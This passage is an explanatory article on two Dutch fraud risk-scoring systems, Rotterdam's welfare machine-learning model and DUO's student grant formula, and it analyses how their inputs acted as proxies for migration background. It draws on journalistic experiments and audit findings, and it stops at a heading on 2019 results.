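# The Rotterdam welfare algorithm and the DUO student grant algorithm: two Dutch fraud-scoring controversies

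## What were the Rotterdam and DUO fraud checks, and why were people scored?

The Rotterdam welfare algorithm and the DUO student grant algorithm were two systems that Dutch public bodies used to decide whose payments to check. From 2017 to 2021, the city of Rotterdam ran a machine-learning model on its files on welfare, the minimum-income benefit that Dutch municipalities pay. From 2012 to June 2023, DUO (Dienst Uitvoering Onderwijs), the national agency that pays student grants and loans, applied a points formula to students who received the higher grant for those living away from their parents. Each system produced a risk score, which ranked people by how likely a check was to find a breach of the rules.

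Neither system took nationality or ethnic origin as an input. But *Methodology*, by Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that had obtained the Rotterdam model, describes an experiment showing that poor Dutch language skills raised a person's score. In June 2023 two Dutch news organisations asked lawyers about 376 cases of students whom DUO had accused, and 97% of the cases involved students with ethnic-minority roots, according to DutchNews' *Ethnic minority students more often accused of financial fraud* (2023). These cases had all reached a lawyer, so they are not a random sample of everyone accused, but the figure was high enough that the education minister wanted an investigation.

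### Two payments and their conditions

Social assistance goes to residents who lack enough income or assets of their own. The amount depends on what else the household receives and who lives there, so recipients have to tell the municipality about changes in either, such as taking a few hours' work or having a partner move in. El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023), in *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, an ethical opinion for the foundation Algorithm Audit, call this duty reasonable but point out that people easily make mistakes with complicated forms and procedures. Rotterdam's training records had a single label for fraud, which covered both deliberate and accidental breaches of the duty.

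The student payment is the out-of-home grant (uitwonendenbeurs). The government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that this grant is higher than the one for students who live with their parents because the two groups have different costs. In 2023 the difference was about €200 a month. To qualify, a student must be registered and actually live at an address that is not a parent's, though it can be the home of a brother or an aunt. DUO was looking for students who had registered at another address but still lived with their parents.

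### What a check could involve, and what it could cost

In Rotterdam a high score led to a re-examination, an interview in which a municipal income consultant went through the recipient's situation. According to Lighthouse Reports, some cases stopped at documents such as bank statements and proof of address, while others went as far as home visits in which investigators reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors could lead to a lower benefit, a large repayment or the loss of the benefit. Lighthouse Reports' earlier investigation, *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, found that thousands of high-scoring recipients had been investigated since 2018 and hundreds had lost their benefits. Recipients could also be fined. In another municipality, Oosterhout, the rules set the fine for a deliberate breach at 100% of the overpaid amount (Gemeente Oosterhout, 2017).

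The city objects to calling its re-examinations fraud checks. In a 2023 letter to the city council, *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (Gemeente Rotterdam), the mayor and aldermen wrote that a re-examination is a periodic interview that mostly turns up mistakes, and that real fraud investigations start from a tip or a concrete signal and never used an algorithm. El Aazani and colleagues accept the distinction in principle, but add that an invitation can still feel like an accusation and that recipients find it stressful. The distinction probably mattered less to recipients than to the city, since a re-examination could also uncover a breach.

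Education minister Eppo Bruins described DUO's four-step procedure in the Ministerie van OCW's *Vervolgstappen controle uitwonendenbeurs* (2024). A computer sorted students into six risk categories. DUO staff then reviewed the list and chose who would get a home visit, a step called manual selection. An outside firm visited the address or questioned the neighbours and wrote a report. Based on that report, DUO decided whether the student owed money.

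DUO reclaimed the grant from the day the student had registered at the address. It added a fine of 50% of the amount reclaimed for, at most, the last twelve months, or 100% for repeat offenders. At €200 a month, one year's undue grant would mean about €2,400 to repay and a €1,200 fine. The then minister explained these rules in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Westerveld (GroenLinks) en De Hoop (PvdA)* (2021), written answers about a student with cancer from whom DUO had demanded money back. DUO eventually waived the fine and the repayment for the months of serious illness. The minister also reported 2,080 home visits, 838 repayment demands and 702 fines in 2016, falling to 1,025, 343 and 307 in 2020.

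### Why agencies rank people, and how else they could choose

Neither Rotterdam nor DUO could check everyone. Rotterdam had about 30,000 welfare recipients and used the model's list to refer roughly 1,000 of them a year to investigators. DUO scored more than 350,000 students between 2012 and 2023 (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, 2025). About 22,000 students received a home visit, based on totals in a later ministerial letter to the Tweede Kamer.

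The simplest way to choose whom to check is by lottery. Everyone has the same chance of a visit, and the results also give an estimate of how common breaches are among all recipients. The drawback is that most checks disturb people who have done nothing wrong. If one recipient in twenty is in breach, nineteen checks out of twenty will find nothing.

An agency can also choose whom to check for a specific reason, such as a neighbour's tip, a mismatch between two files or a theme like undeclared assets. This avoids checking people about whom there is no particular doubt, but it misses anything nobody has reported or thought to look for.

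A risk score ranks people about whom the agency has received no tip, based on how closely they match a profile of the typical offender. Rotterdam defended this as efficient and considerate, since people with low scores would face fewer pointless interviews. The interior minister relayed that argument in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Leijten (SP)* (2022). The argument holds for people with low scores, but the interviews they avoid go to others, including honest people who share traits with past offenders.

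Rotterdam built its profile of offenders from data, while DUO drew on its investigators' experience. Rotterdam used a program that searched past investigations for patterns that separated breaches from clean files, and the city built the model anew each year as new results came in, according to *Re-examining benefit recipients*, an entry in the government's public Algorithm Register. DUO used a formula based only on a student's age, type of education and distance from the parental home. Such a formula is easy to explain to the person it selects, whereas El Aazani and colleagues judged Rotterdam's method too complex to explain to citizens in any useful way. They also warn against trusting a profile because it is simple, since officials can write their own assumptions into it and need statistical evidence for their choices just as a model-builder does.

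### The childcare-benefits scandal

By 2023 the Dutch public had reason to distrust such scores. The tax office had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros each, in a scandal that broke in 2019. DutchNews' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021) reports Amnesty International's finding that the office's risk model considered whether parents were Dutch citizens and gave non-Dutch parents higher scores. It remains unclear how much of the damage the model caused. Parliament passed motions asking the government to remove nationality, ethnicity and place of birth from official risk models. A government-wide search for improper uses followed, which the responsible state secretary described in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Bouchallikh en Bromet (beiden GroenLinks)* (2021). Because the search was for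 models that used these traits, it could easily miss a formula based on age, schooling and distance. A DUO spokesman said in 2023 that the scandal had given the agency no reason to re-evaluate its methods.

### Proxies and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating people worse because of a protected trait such as ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage without adequate justification. This usually happens through a proxy, a seemingly neutral trait that is correlated with a protected one. Holstege and colleagues cite a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on Spanish pension rules that distinguished between full-time and part-time workers. The rules did not mention sex, but more than 80% of Spain's part-time workers were women, and the court found indirect discrimination. In welfare files, language and postcode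 can similarly be proxies for ethnic origin.

A rule with such an effect can still be lawful. Under EU law, the body using it must show that the rule pursues a legitimate aim and that its means are appropriate and necessary. Preventing misuse of public money is clearly a legitimate aim. It is harder to show that the means are appropriate, because the traits have to predict breaches, and they are necessary only if no less intrusive method would work. The interior minister told parliament in 2022 that only very weighty reasons in exceptional situations could justify distinctions based on ethnic background itself.

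The usual first measurement of a disadvantage is statistical parity, the condition that two groups are flagged as high risk at the same rate. With d = 1 for a high-risk flag and G for membership of a group, Lighthouse Reports writes it as

P(d = 1 | G = 1) = P(d = 1 | G = 0).

Controlled statistical parity is the same condition tested on people who are alike in every other recorded trait, C:

P(d = 1 | G = 1, C = c) = P(d = 1 | G = 0, C = c).

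Controlled parity isolates the effect of a single trait on the score, which is useful for a model with hundreds of inputs. But it is poor at detecting proxies, because it holds them constant. DUO's formula always gave the same score to two students of the same age, in the same type of education and at the same distance from their parents, whatever their background. It therefore automatically satisfied controlled parity for migration background, no matter how unequal its overall effect was.

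### Why unequal rates do not settle the matter

Suppose a town has 1,000 welfare recipients who grew up speaking Dutch and 1,000 who learned it as adults. A risk score flags 100 of the native speakers and 200 of the later learners, so statistical parity fails by a factor of two. If checks find breaches in 40 of the 100 and 80 of the 200, a flag is right 40% of the time in both groups, and the town can argue that the gap in flags follows a gap in base rates, the share of each group that is really in breach. If checks instead find 40 breaches in each group, the town has checked an extra 100 later learners without finding any more breaches. The flagging rates are the same in both cases, so an auditor who has only those rates cannot tell which case applies. Lighthouse Reports was in that position with Rotterdam, which withheld the outcomes per group on privacy grounds.

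Even the first version is open to objection, because investigators visit 60 native speakers and 120 later learners who have broken no rule. An honest later learner is therefore about twice as likely to get a visit as an honest native speaker. In a well-known American dispute over the same kind of gap, the newsroom ProPublica found that a tool for predicting reoffending wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. Whether equal accuracy excuses such a gap is a legal and ethical question that better measurement will not settle.

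Past fraud records are an unreliable guide to base rates because they depend on who was checked and how. Suppose both groups in the town had a true rate of 5%, and officials checked 400 later learners and 100 native speakers. If they caught every breach, they would find 20 among the later learners and 5 among the native speakers, and anyone comparing only those counts would wrongly conclude that later learners broke the rules more often. Dividing by the number of checks corrects this if officials chose people in the same way and looked equally hard in both groups. But if they used home visits that uncovered 80% of breaches among later learners, and letters that uncovered 40% among native speakers, the records would show rates of 4% and 2%. A model trained on those records would learn a difference that does not exist and lead officials to visit even more later learners.

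According to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI*, Rotterdam's model was trained only on data about people the city had already re-examined. The city maintains that its consultants conducted every re-examination in the same way, regardless of how the person had been selected. That would help with unequal scrutiny during re-examinations, but not with any bias in who was selected for them. El Aazani and colleagues recommend continuously checking a random sample alongside any profile, because the agency's earlier suspicions don't influence the results from that sample.

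### Timeline

Rotterdam's model was in the national newspapers by April 2021, while the city was still using it. *Gekleurde technologie*, a report by the city's independent auditor, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, had warned that the welfare model could produce biased outcomes, with low literacy acting as a proxy. The city put the model on hold in mid-2021. The Algorithm Register gives February 2022 as the end date, but the city's own letter dates the last use to 2021. Lighthouse Reports published its detailed exposure of the model, in the Suspicion Machines series, in 2023, after the city had shelved it. DUO had been selecting students by risk since a series of pilots, which a ministerial letter to the Tweede Kamer dates to 2009–2012. In 2010 the participating municipalities visited about 1,000 students, according to an earlier report to the Tweede Kamer. DUO stopped only after the press reports of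 June 2023.

| Date | Rotterdam | DUO |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–2012 | | Pilot home visits to students selected by risk |
| 2012 | | Regular risk-based checks begin |
| January 2017 | Model comes into use | Formula in use |
| April 2021 | Court of audit warns of biased outcomes | Formula in use |
| Mid-2021 | City puts the model on hold | Formula in use |
| 18 December 2021 | Broadcaster's programme Argos reports on the model | Formula in use |
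| 6 March 2023 | Suspicion Machines series appears | Formula in use |
| June 2023 | City halts work on a successor model | Press reports appear; minister stops the selection method; random checks replace it |
| 1 March 2024 | | Minister acknowledges indirect discrimination; government apologises |
| 29 October 2024 | | Court rejects DUO's evidence in a student's case |
| November 2024 | | Minister announces the reversal of fines and repayments since 2012 |

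## How did Rotterdam's model work, and whom did it flag?

Outsiders know more about Rotterdam's model than about almost any other welfare risk score, partly because the city was open about it and partly because the city made a mistake. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries. The newsroom contacted dozens of cities, and only Rotterdam would share its code. The city also supplied a list of inputs with their relative importance, its own performance evaluations and the handbook for its data scientists. In autumn 2022, facing the prospect of a court case, it agreed to hand over the model file, which made it possible to calculate scores.

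Rotterdam refused to release the training data, the past cases used to train its model. Instead it sent a web page with charts of each input, and the journalists found the underlying records in the page's source code. The records covered 12,707 people and did not include names, phone numbers or postcodes. The city confirmed its mistake, reported it to its privacy officer and asked Lighthouse Reports to delete the data. Lighthouse Reports decided to keep the records until publication so it could run the city's model on real people's files. But it never obtained the labels showing which people had been found in breach when investigated.

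### The inputs

The consulting firm Accenture built the first version of the model, and the city took over development in 2018. The journalists tested the version in use in 2020 and 2021. Wired, a technology magazine, published the results with Lighthouse Reports. The Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that supported the reporting, republished the articles.

The model had 315 inputs. Some were fairly obviously relevant to a benefit check, such as household composition and missed appointments. Others included the length of a person's last relationship, how often they had emailed the city and whether they played sports. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), 54 inputs recorded caseworkers' judgements of traits such as a person's appearance or ability to influence others.

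Some of this information lost its meaning when it was converted into inputs for the model. Caseworkers could write a general comment about someone, but the program recorded only whether the field was empty. A comment that a man showed no desire to achieve results therefore had the same effect as a comment that he did. The caseworkers' manual did not mention that their notes would be used to calculate a risk score. Another field stored the person's language as one of 265 number codes. About half the people in the data had the code 0, which the city could not explain.

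The city's own list of the model's inputs includes age, medical exemptions from job-seeking and psychological problems that hinder work. This contradicts the Algorithm Register entry, which states that the model did not process age or health status. Richard Moti, then the alderman for work and income, published the list in August 2021, and *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) reproduces part of it.

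### From 500 trees to one score

The model was a gradient boosting machine, which combines many small decision trees. A decision tree is a set of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a person is female or has children. Each answer determines the next question, and the last answer leads to a number. Rotterdam's trees had at most nine questions each.

The program starts with a tree that separates past breaches from clean files as well as it can. It then looks at where the predictions were wrong and builds a second tree to correct them, a third to correct what is still wrong, and so on up to 500. To score a new person with characteristics x, it adds up the numbers from all the trees:

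F(x) = t₁(x) + t₂(x) + … + t₅₀₀(x).

The program then converts the total, F(x), to a score between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no outcome, the usual formula is 1 / (1 + e^(−F(x))), which turns a total of 0 into a score of 0.5 and higher totals into scores closer to 1.

Because each question depends on earlier answers, the same trait can affect two people differently. The Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023) follows Pepita Ceelie, a 61-year-old recipient, as she enters her details into a reconstruction of the model. An imaginary average person starts with a risk score of 0.3483. Having no plan to find work raises the score to 0.4174, 20 years in the same home lowers it to 0.3891, and living outside central Rotterdam brings it back above 0.4. Changing the person from male to female then raises it by about 0.1, to 0.5123. Across the dataset, the average effect of gender was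 about 0.02. Ceelie's son and her divorce helped bring her score to 0.643, which counted as high risk. In 2021, the model had selected her for an investigation that lasted more than five months and found no wrongdoing.

Each year the city invited the 1,000 to 1,500 recipients with the highest scores, skipping people it had examined recently. Lighthouse Reports treated a larger group, the top 10% or about 3,000 people, as high risk. Rotterdam's own code used this cut-off. The city did not necessarily examine the same people in consecutive years, so anyone in that group was likely to be invited at some point. The model selected at most a third of the people the city investigated each year. The city chose the rest by other methods, such as random samples and checks on a theme like single men in one neighbourhood.

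### How accurate was it?

Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model 50% more accurate than random selection. In a random sample of recipients, about 21% had broken a rule, deliberately or not. If the 50% refers to the share of checks that find a breach, the model would have raised that share to about 32%, and about two thirds of the people it selected would still have had nothing wrong with their benefits.

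Lighthouse Reports also obtained the model's ROC curve, a standard graph of how well a score separates two groups. For every cut-off, it plots the share of people in breach who score above the cut-off against the share of people not in breach who do. Random scores produce a diagonal line, because any cut-off catches the same share of both groups. A good model's curve rises far above the diagonal. Rotterdam's was only slightly above it, and Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at the company Hugging Face, called the model "essentially random guessing".

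Mitchell's verdict and a 50% improvement can both describe the same model. Suppose 6,300 of 30,000 recipients (21%) are in breach. Checking 3,000 recipients at random would find about 630 of them, and using a model that is 50% better would find 945, or 15% of everyone in breach. The other 2,055 checks would fall on 8.7% of the 23,700 people who are not in breach. Plotting those two rates gives a point not far above the diagonal. A city might still value finding 315 more breaches, but Rekenkamer Rotterdam found that the city did not evaluate whether its algorithms outperformed the older methods they replaced.

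The evaluation may also be a poor guide to how the model did in practice. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Bouchallikh en Bromet* (2021), the state secretary explained that the city tested the model's patterns on past investigations held out of training. Those test cases came from the same unrepresentative pool as the training cases. About half the people in it had a breach on record, compared with 21% in the random sample. Many had entered the pool through anonymous tips or theme checks, so the model may have learned patterns that reflected how officials chose people. The city would not disclose how each person had entered the pool.

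The training data included only 52 people under 27. About 7% of Rotterdam's recipients were that young, so a representative dataset of the same size would have included about 880. Yet age was the most important input, with nearly three times the weight of the next one, and changing age alone could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559. Scores fell steadily with age, so the pattern did not depend entirely on those 52 people, but the training data included very few of the youngest recipients, who got the highest scores.

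### Testing one trait at a time

To test statistical parity, the journalists scored the real records and counted how many people in each group were in the top 10% of scores. If 17% of a group is in the top 10%, the group is over-represented by a factor of 1.7.

To test controlled parity for gender, the team made two copies of the whole dataset, set everyone to male in one and female in the other, and scored both. It left the remaining fields as they were, so each person served as their own comparison. Some fields had to change together because, for example, a parent must have at least one child, and the team found more than 130 such rules. It also ran the tests on artificial records that imitated the real ones, in case using the model's training data had affected the results. The results were mostly similar.

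The model flagged 113 of every 1,000 women and 90 of every 1,000 men (factors of 1.13 and 0.90), so women were about 1.25 times as likely as men to be flagged. In the real records, women's average score was only 0.01 higher than men's, but the difference grew to almost 0.02 when the team changed only gender. Being female raised the score, and other differences between the women and men in the data partly offset this effect. In the artificial records, men were slightly more likely than women to be flagged until the team held everything else constant.

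Language had a much larger effect. When the team set all the language inputs to poor Dutch for everyone, 2.22 times as many people crossed the cut-off as when it set them to good Dutch. One input recorded whether people had passed the language requirement that comes with Dutch welfare. Those who had not were almost twice as likely to be flagged as those who had, and more than 1.5 times as likely with all else equal. Turkish speakers were under-represented among the high scores, so the model did not penalise every group with a migration background. But the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which advises the government, considers selecting people as high risk by language to be indirect discrimination by origin.

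In the real records, parents were over-represented among flagged people by a factor of almost 1.7. Changing every record to show a parent of one child produced a factor of only 1.09, so most of the gap came from traits that often go with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship. People in financial trouble were also over-represented by a factor of 1.7, and they were more than twice as likely to be flagged as people without such trouble. This comparison also uses the real records, so other traits may account for part of the difference.

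### Combining the traits

The model was meant to find combinations of traits, so the journalists also invented several profiles, drawing on interviews with more than a dozen people the city had investigated. The table starts with a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam and changes his traits step by step, using figures from the Pulitzer Center. Position 30,000 is the highest risk, and anyone above 27,000 is in the top tenth.

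| Profile | Change | Places gained | New position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical man | None | | 16,815 |
| Single mother | Female | 4,542 | 21,357 |
| | Two children | 2,134 | 23,491 |
| | Single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 |
| | Trouble paying bills | 1,959 | 28,717 |
| Migrant man | Speaks Arabic and not Dutch | 3,396 | 20,211 |
| | Roommates, in a mostly migrant neighbourhood | 5,245 | 25,456 |
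| | Caseworker doubts he will find work | 3,290 | 28,746 |

The positions are approximate because the city did not release its real ranking. The journalists instead simulated 30,000 scores from the average and spread that the city gave them.

They then combined the two profiles, changing the data so that everyone in the dataset was a migrant mother. More than 26% scored above the high-risk threshold, over five times as many as when everyone was a single Dutch man with the opposite traits. This is close to a worst case, because the team chose traits it already knew raised the score. The gap between the average migrant woman and the average Dutch-born man on welfare was probably much smaller, though nobody outside the city can calculate it for the whole welfare population.

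### What the experiment could not measure

The journalists could not calculate error rates by group because they did not have the outcome labels. Results from the city's random checks would have been the best data for this, but Lighthouse Reports did not know which of the 12,707 people had been picked for those checks.

The skewed training data also affects the size of the results. People in that data scored higher than recipients in general, so the cut-off the team derived from it was higher than the real-world one. With an estimate of the real-world cut-off, nearly half of the migrant-mother copies counted as high risk, instead of 26%. The team found broadly the same patterns with several other cut-offs, so the direction of the results is more reliable than the exact ratios.

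Changing one field at a time can also create unrealistic profiles, such as someone over 60 with a small child. The model may never have scored anyone like that in practice, so its scores for these profiles are weak evidence of how it scored real recipients. Finally, the journalists tested only the last of the city's yearly models. About 70% of its inputs, including gender and language, were already in the 2017–2018 version. The earlier models may therefore have behaved similarly, but nobody has published a test of them.

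### The city's reply

Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and told Lighthouse Reports that its own tests had led to similar conclusions. It acknowledged that the model could never be completely free of bias and that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migration background. It also pointed out that some Dutch-born residents have low literacy. Annemarie de Rotte, the city's director of income, said Rotterdam had opened up the model partly to learn from others.

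The city's code included a script to check whether the model flagged people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status too often. The data scientists' handbook did not mention the script, and the city confirmed that it had never used it. De Rotte said, however, that the city had run similar checks and found some groups over-represented among the highest scores. Yet in 2021, the year the city stopped using the model, Moti still insisted there was no bias in its input or output.

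### Why use stopped in 2021

Moti had some support from the city's internal auditors, Concern Auditing, whom the city had asked to examine the model before the outside criticism began. According to the Tweede Kamer answers of June 2021, the auditors concluded that the developers had thought carefully about preventing bias. They noted that the inputs did not include nationality and that the data were pseudonymised, but neither precaution prevents bias through proxies.

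Rekenkamer Rotterdam's April 2021 report was much more critical. Besides its warning about low literacy, it found that nobody could trace how the city had made its ethical choices, and that recipients could not see what part the model had played in their invitation. The city accepted all six recommendations. Within days, FNV and Platform Burgerrechten (2021), a trade union federation and a civil-rights group, urged the council to halt the profiling until it was clear whether this could be lawful.

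The city did not stop using the model immediately. It told Lighthouse Reports that it had changed the selection of inputs four times before withdrawing the model, and that it suspended use after internal assessments found bias it could not eliminate. The Pulitzer Center attributes the pause to the Rekenkamer's investigation. Both explanations are probably right, since the Rekenkamer publicly questioned the proxies and the city then could not defend them after its own tests. The warning about language came from the Rekenkamer, Rotterdam's own auditor, although Wired's account of the model's workings credits it to the Netherlands Court of Audit, the national auditor.

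Wired dates the suspension to late 2021, not the middle of the year, and some later texts put it in 2023. In their abstract, van Schie and colleagues write that Rotterdam dropped the model in 2023 because of the Lighthouse Reports investigation, but their table lists its use as ending in 2021. The confusion probably comes from the successor model, which the city stopped working on in 2023.

### Could the city have known from the list of inputs?

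Van Schie and colleagues argue that Rotterdam could have recognised the bias against migrant mothers before running the model, by considering the input categories alongside the history of Dutch welfare. They trace a long tradition of scrutinising families without a male breadwinner, including publicly funded research in the 1970s that linked Surinamese and Antillean family life to single motherhood and welfare dependence. They find the same preoccupations in the model's inputs. On a scale where age has an importance of 100, the time since someone received a language requirement has 15.15, the length of the current relationship 12.44, a mother's age at her first child's birth 11.17, the number of children 10.85 and being a woman 9.90.

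These importance figures show how much the model relied on an input, but not whether the input raised or lowered the score. They also exist only after the model has been trained. The city could not have learned from the list alone that older people would score lower or that Turkish speakers would be under-represented, which the journalists' experiment later showed. But the list was enough to justify a warning, and the Rekenkamer raised its concern about low literacy almost two years before Lighthouse Reports published its measurements.

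Reviewing each input would still have left room for disagreement. El Aazani and colleagues did such a review in 2023 and rejected gender, postcode, low literacy, number of children and assertiveness as grounds for selection. They accepted age, the input with the largest effect, on condition that the city manage the risks. They would allow more use of traits like low literacy if the purpose were to help people with their paperwork.

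Rotterdam removed gender and several language and health inputs in 2021 but kept the number of children and the mother's age at her first child's birth. Since that last input describes mothers, a model could probably have used it to identify many of the women even without a gender input.

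## How did DUO choose which students to check, and was the choice biased?

For the June 2023 press reports, the investigative platform Investico, the youth news programme NOS op 3 and the Higher Education Press Agency asked 32 lawyers who had defended students against DUO about their cases. The student had a migration background in 367 of the 376 cases (97.6%).

Chance is unlikely to explain such a high figure. In 2014 about 28% of students with the out-of-home grant were born abroad or had a parent born abroad, and among MBO students in 2019 the share was 53%. But the lawyers' cases can't show where the imbalance arose. A student reaches court only after a score, selection by DUO staff, a home visit, a decision and usually a rejected objection, and any of these steps could have changed the proportions. Some students pay without hiring a lawyer, and the lawyers who answered may have had unusual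 clients. The figure could also reflect a real difference in how often groups misused the grant.

DUO at first defended its method. After the childcare-benefits scandal, it had reviewed its formula only for direct discrimination and concluded there was none, according to Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), a study DUO commissioned after the press reports. DUO also left the formula out of the government-wide search for models that used origin.

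More than a year before the press reports, DUO told the minister that it had never found judgements influenced by a student's nationality or cultural background, but that it could not rule out a blind spot, according to its *Intern onderzoek controle uitwonendenbeurs* (2024). It proposed an outside investigation but had not yet carried out that proposal when the story broke. Warnings from outside were rare, even though the criteria had been public since 2012. A manual search of eleven years of objections and appeals found two that raised profiling, according to *Onderzoek misbruik uitwonendenbeurs* (2024), a study by the consulting firm PwC for the education ministry. DUO handled objections on paper, which made such patterns hard to spot.

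Education minister Robbert Dijkgraaf suspended the algorithm, and DUO stopped using it on 21 June 2023. Courts paused pending cases during the ministry's investigation.

### The formula

DUO calculated each student's score as follows:

score = education factor × (distance-and-age points + registration adjustment).

The education factor was 1.2 for MBO 1-2, 1.1 for MBO 3-4, 1.0 for HBO and 0.8 for university. The points came from a table that combined nine bands of distance to the parents with five age bands. Younger students and those living closer to their parents generally got more points. The adjustment depended on differences between the student's age in DUO's files and in the municipal register, and on how long the student had lived away from home.

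Scores ran from 0 to 180, and DUO divided them into six categories: very high (80 and above), high (60–79), medium (40–59), low (20–39), very low (1–19) and unknown (0). The unknown category mainly covered students for whom DUO could not calculate the distance to their parents. "High risk" below means the top two categories.

Suppose a 21-year-old registered 3 km from her parents gets 65 points for that combination and no adjustment. If she attends an MBO 1-2 course, she has a high score of 1.2 × 65 = 78. If she attends university, she has a medium score of 0.8 × 65 = 52. Before this weighting, an MBO 1-2 student needed 50 points to count as high risk and a university student needed 75.

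DUO fixed every number in advance, and anyone with the tables could have worked out a score by hand, without machine learning or AI. The criteria came from a pilot in the Twente region, where officials relied on experience, common sense and a manual search for patterns in lists of students. They had noticed, for example, families whose children registered at each other's addresses. DUO then set the weights in 2010 using data on 934 students. Nobody can now establish how it chose those students, and the formulas are missing from the surviving spreadsheet. If investigators had picked the students on suspicion, the weights may simply have reflected those suspicions.

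### Manual selection

DUO staff went through a list for each region, roughly from the highest score to the lowest, and chose as many students as the outside firms could visit. They were instructed to skip couples, single parents and residents of student houses, among others, and to look for students registered near their parents, with a family that had small children, with unrelated elderly people, or in a home with less than 12 square metres per resident. They could also move a student up the list for an unusual living situation, such as being young and living with relatives.

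Distance from the parents' home therefore counted twice, once in the risk score and again when staff chose whom to visit. In 2014, students registered in the same postcode as their parents had an average score 3.7 times the overall average, but their chance of a visit was 8.3 times the average. For students up to 1 km away, the figures were 3.0 and 6.8. Algorithm Audit called this an overreaction by staff and thought the working instructions had probably caused it.

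PwC held 52 interviews with current and former staff of DUO and the ministry and reviewed about 3,500 documents, but could not reproduce how staff chose students. A small group did the desk research, picked the students and decided on the grants, with little internal checking. PwC also found that DUO's annual reports to the ministry were mostly about money, so they gave nobody a reason to ask which students were being visited.

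### The 2014 students, step by step

DUO does not record students' origin, so Algorithm Audit could not measure bias by migration background in its first report. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, later matched DUO's files with countries of birth and supplied totals for groups of students. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) used these totals to study everyone who had the grant on 1 February 2014. New HBO and university students lost access to it the following year. The addendum appeared in May 2024, two months after the government's apology.

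| Step in 2014 | Students | Share with a non-European migration background | Their chance relative to students of Dutch origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received the grant | 248,650 | 22.0% | |
| Rated high risk | 42,800 | 36.0% | 2.0 |
| Picked by staff | 2,810 | 63.2% | 6.2 |
| Visit found no misuse | 1,570 | 45.5% | 3.0 |
| Visit found misuse | 1,240 | 86.3% | |

Multiplying the ratios in the last column would count the effect of the score twice, because the 6.2 compares students' chances from the start of the process and so already includes it. Comparing students with similar scores better isolates what happened during manual selection. Among those rated high risk, students with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be picked as students of Dutch origin. Among those with lower scores, they were 1.8 times as likely.

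Working down the list by score probably explains only part of the 5.5. It could explain some of it because staff started at the top and "high risk" covers scores from 60 to 180. But students with a non-European background made up 73.9% of the high-risk students whom staff picked, compared with 43.5% of the very-high category. Even among MBO 1-2 students living within 1 km of their parents, the share was only 57.5%.

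The count of 2,810 covers students on the February 2014 list whose check had a known outcome. The first report's figure for the same list is 3,179 because it includes 375 checks without a result, for instance when the student was not at home or refused the visit. Both counts leave out students who first received the grant later in the year.

### Two proxies and one trait that worked the other way

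Type of education was a strong proxy for non-European background. In 2014, 63.3% of MBO 1-2 students with the grant had a non-European background, compared with 13.2% of university students. The formula multiplied the MBO 1-2 students' points by 1.2 and the university students' points by 0.8. Distance from the parents' home was also a proxy. The share of students with a non-European background was 42.1% among those living up to 1 km from their parents and 11.1% among those more than 50 km away.

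The formula gave more points to younger students. Students with a non-European background were older on average, and made up 43.2% of recipients aged 25 and over, so their age lowered their scores somewhat, but not enough to cancel the effects of education and distance.

DUO's selection mostly affected students born in the Netherlands. Children of non-European migrants made up 12.5% of recipients but 32.5% of the very-high category. Students who had themselves migrated from outside Europe more often ended up in the unknown category, because DUO was less likely to know who or where their parents were.

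What happened during manual selection is harder to explain. DUO had stopped visiting student houses after checks on 366 residents in Groningen in 2013 found little misuse and raised practical and legal problems. If students of Dutch origin were more likely to live in such houses, excluding the houses would have removed many of these students from the list. Instructions to look at crowded homes and at students living with relatives could have added students from migrant families. Both explanations are plausible, but nobody has measured how much either contributed.

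Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, but it did not investigate what caused the gap, so this is weak evidence either way. Staff could see students' names on the list, and the first report had recommended considering whether to hide them.

### From 6.2 to 3.0

Students with a non-European background were 6.2 times as likely to be picked, but only 3.0 times as likely to get a visit that found no misuse. The second ratio is lower because visits to these students more often ended in a finding of misuse. The addendum's totals imply that this happened in about 60% of their visits and about 17% of visits to everyone else. (In one place the addendum gives 40.5% instead of 45.5% as their share of the visits that found nothing, but only 45.5% fits the ratio of 3.0.)

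Visits to students with a non-European background found much more misuse than other visits. This counts against the simplest explanation, that prejudice led staff to send investigators to these students on flimsy grounds, because such visits would be expected to find less. It does not show that these students misused the grant more often, because the students visited were not typical of either group. Staff may have picked the most suspicious living situations in one group and a more mixed set in the other. The findings of misuse were also DUO's own judgements, and Algorithm Audit could not test whether investigators judged similar homes in the same way.

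DUO also missed most of the misuse. In a random sample of 387 students in 2014, 14 (3.6%) were misusing the grant. That rate would mean about 9,000 students among all recipients, although the true number could be quite different because the estimate rests on only 14 cases. DUO found 1,240 through its selected visits. The backgrounds of the rest are unknown, and the random sample is too small to compare misuse rates by origin.

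The ratio of 3.0 is still a real difference in burden. About 1.3% of recipients with a non-European background got a visit that found nothing, compared with 0.4% of recipients of Dutch origin.

Algorithm Audit found no bias at the objection stage, where DUO upheld objections equally often for all groups. Students with a non-European background filed between 79% and 85% of the objections in the four years examined. This share is lower than the lawyers' figure of 97.6%, which covered all migration backgrounds, but it broadly confirms the journalists' findings.

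### The odd result for 2019

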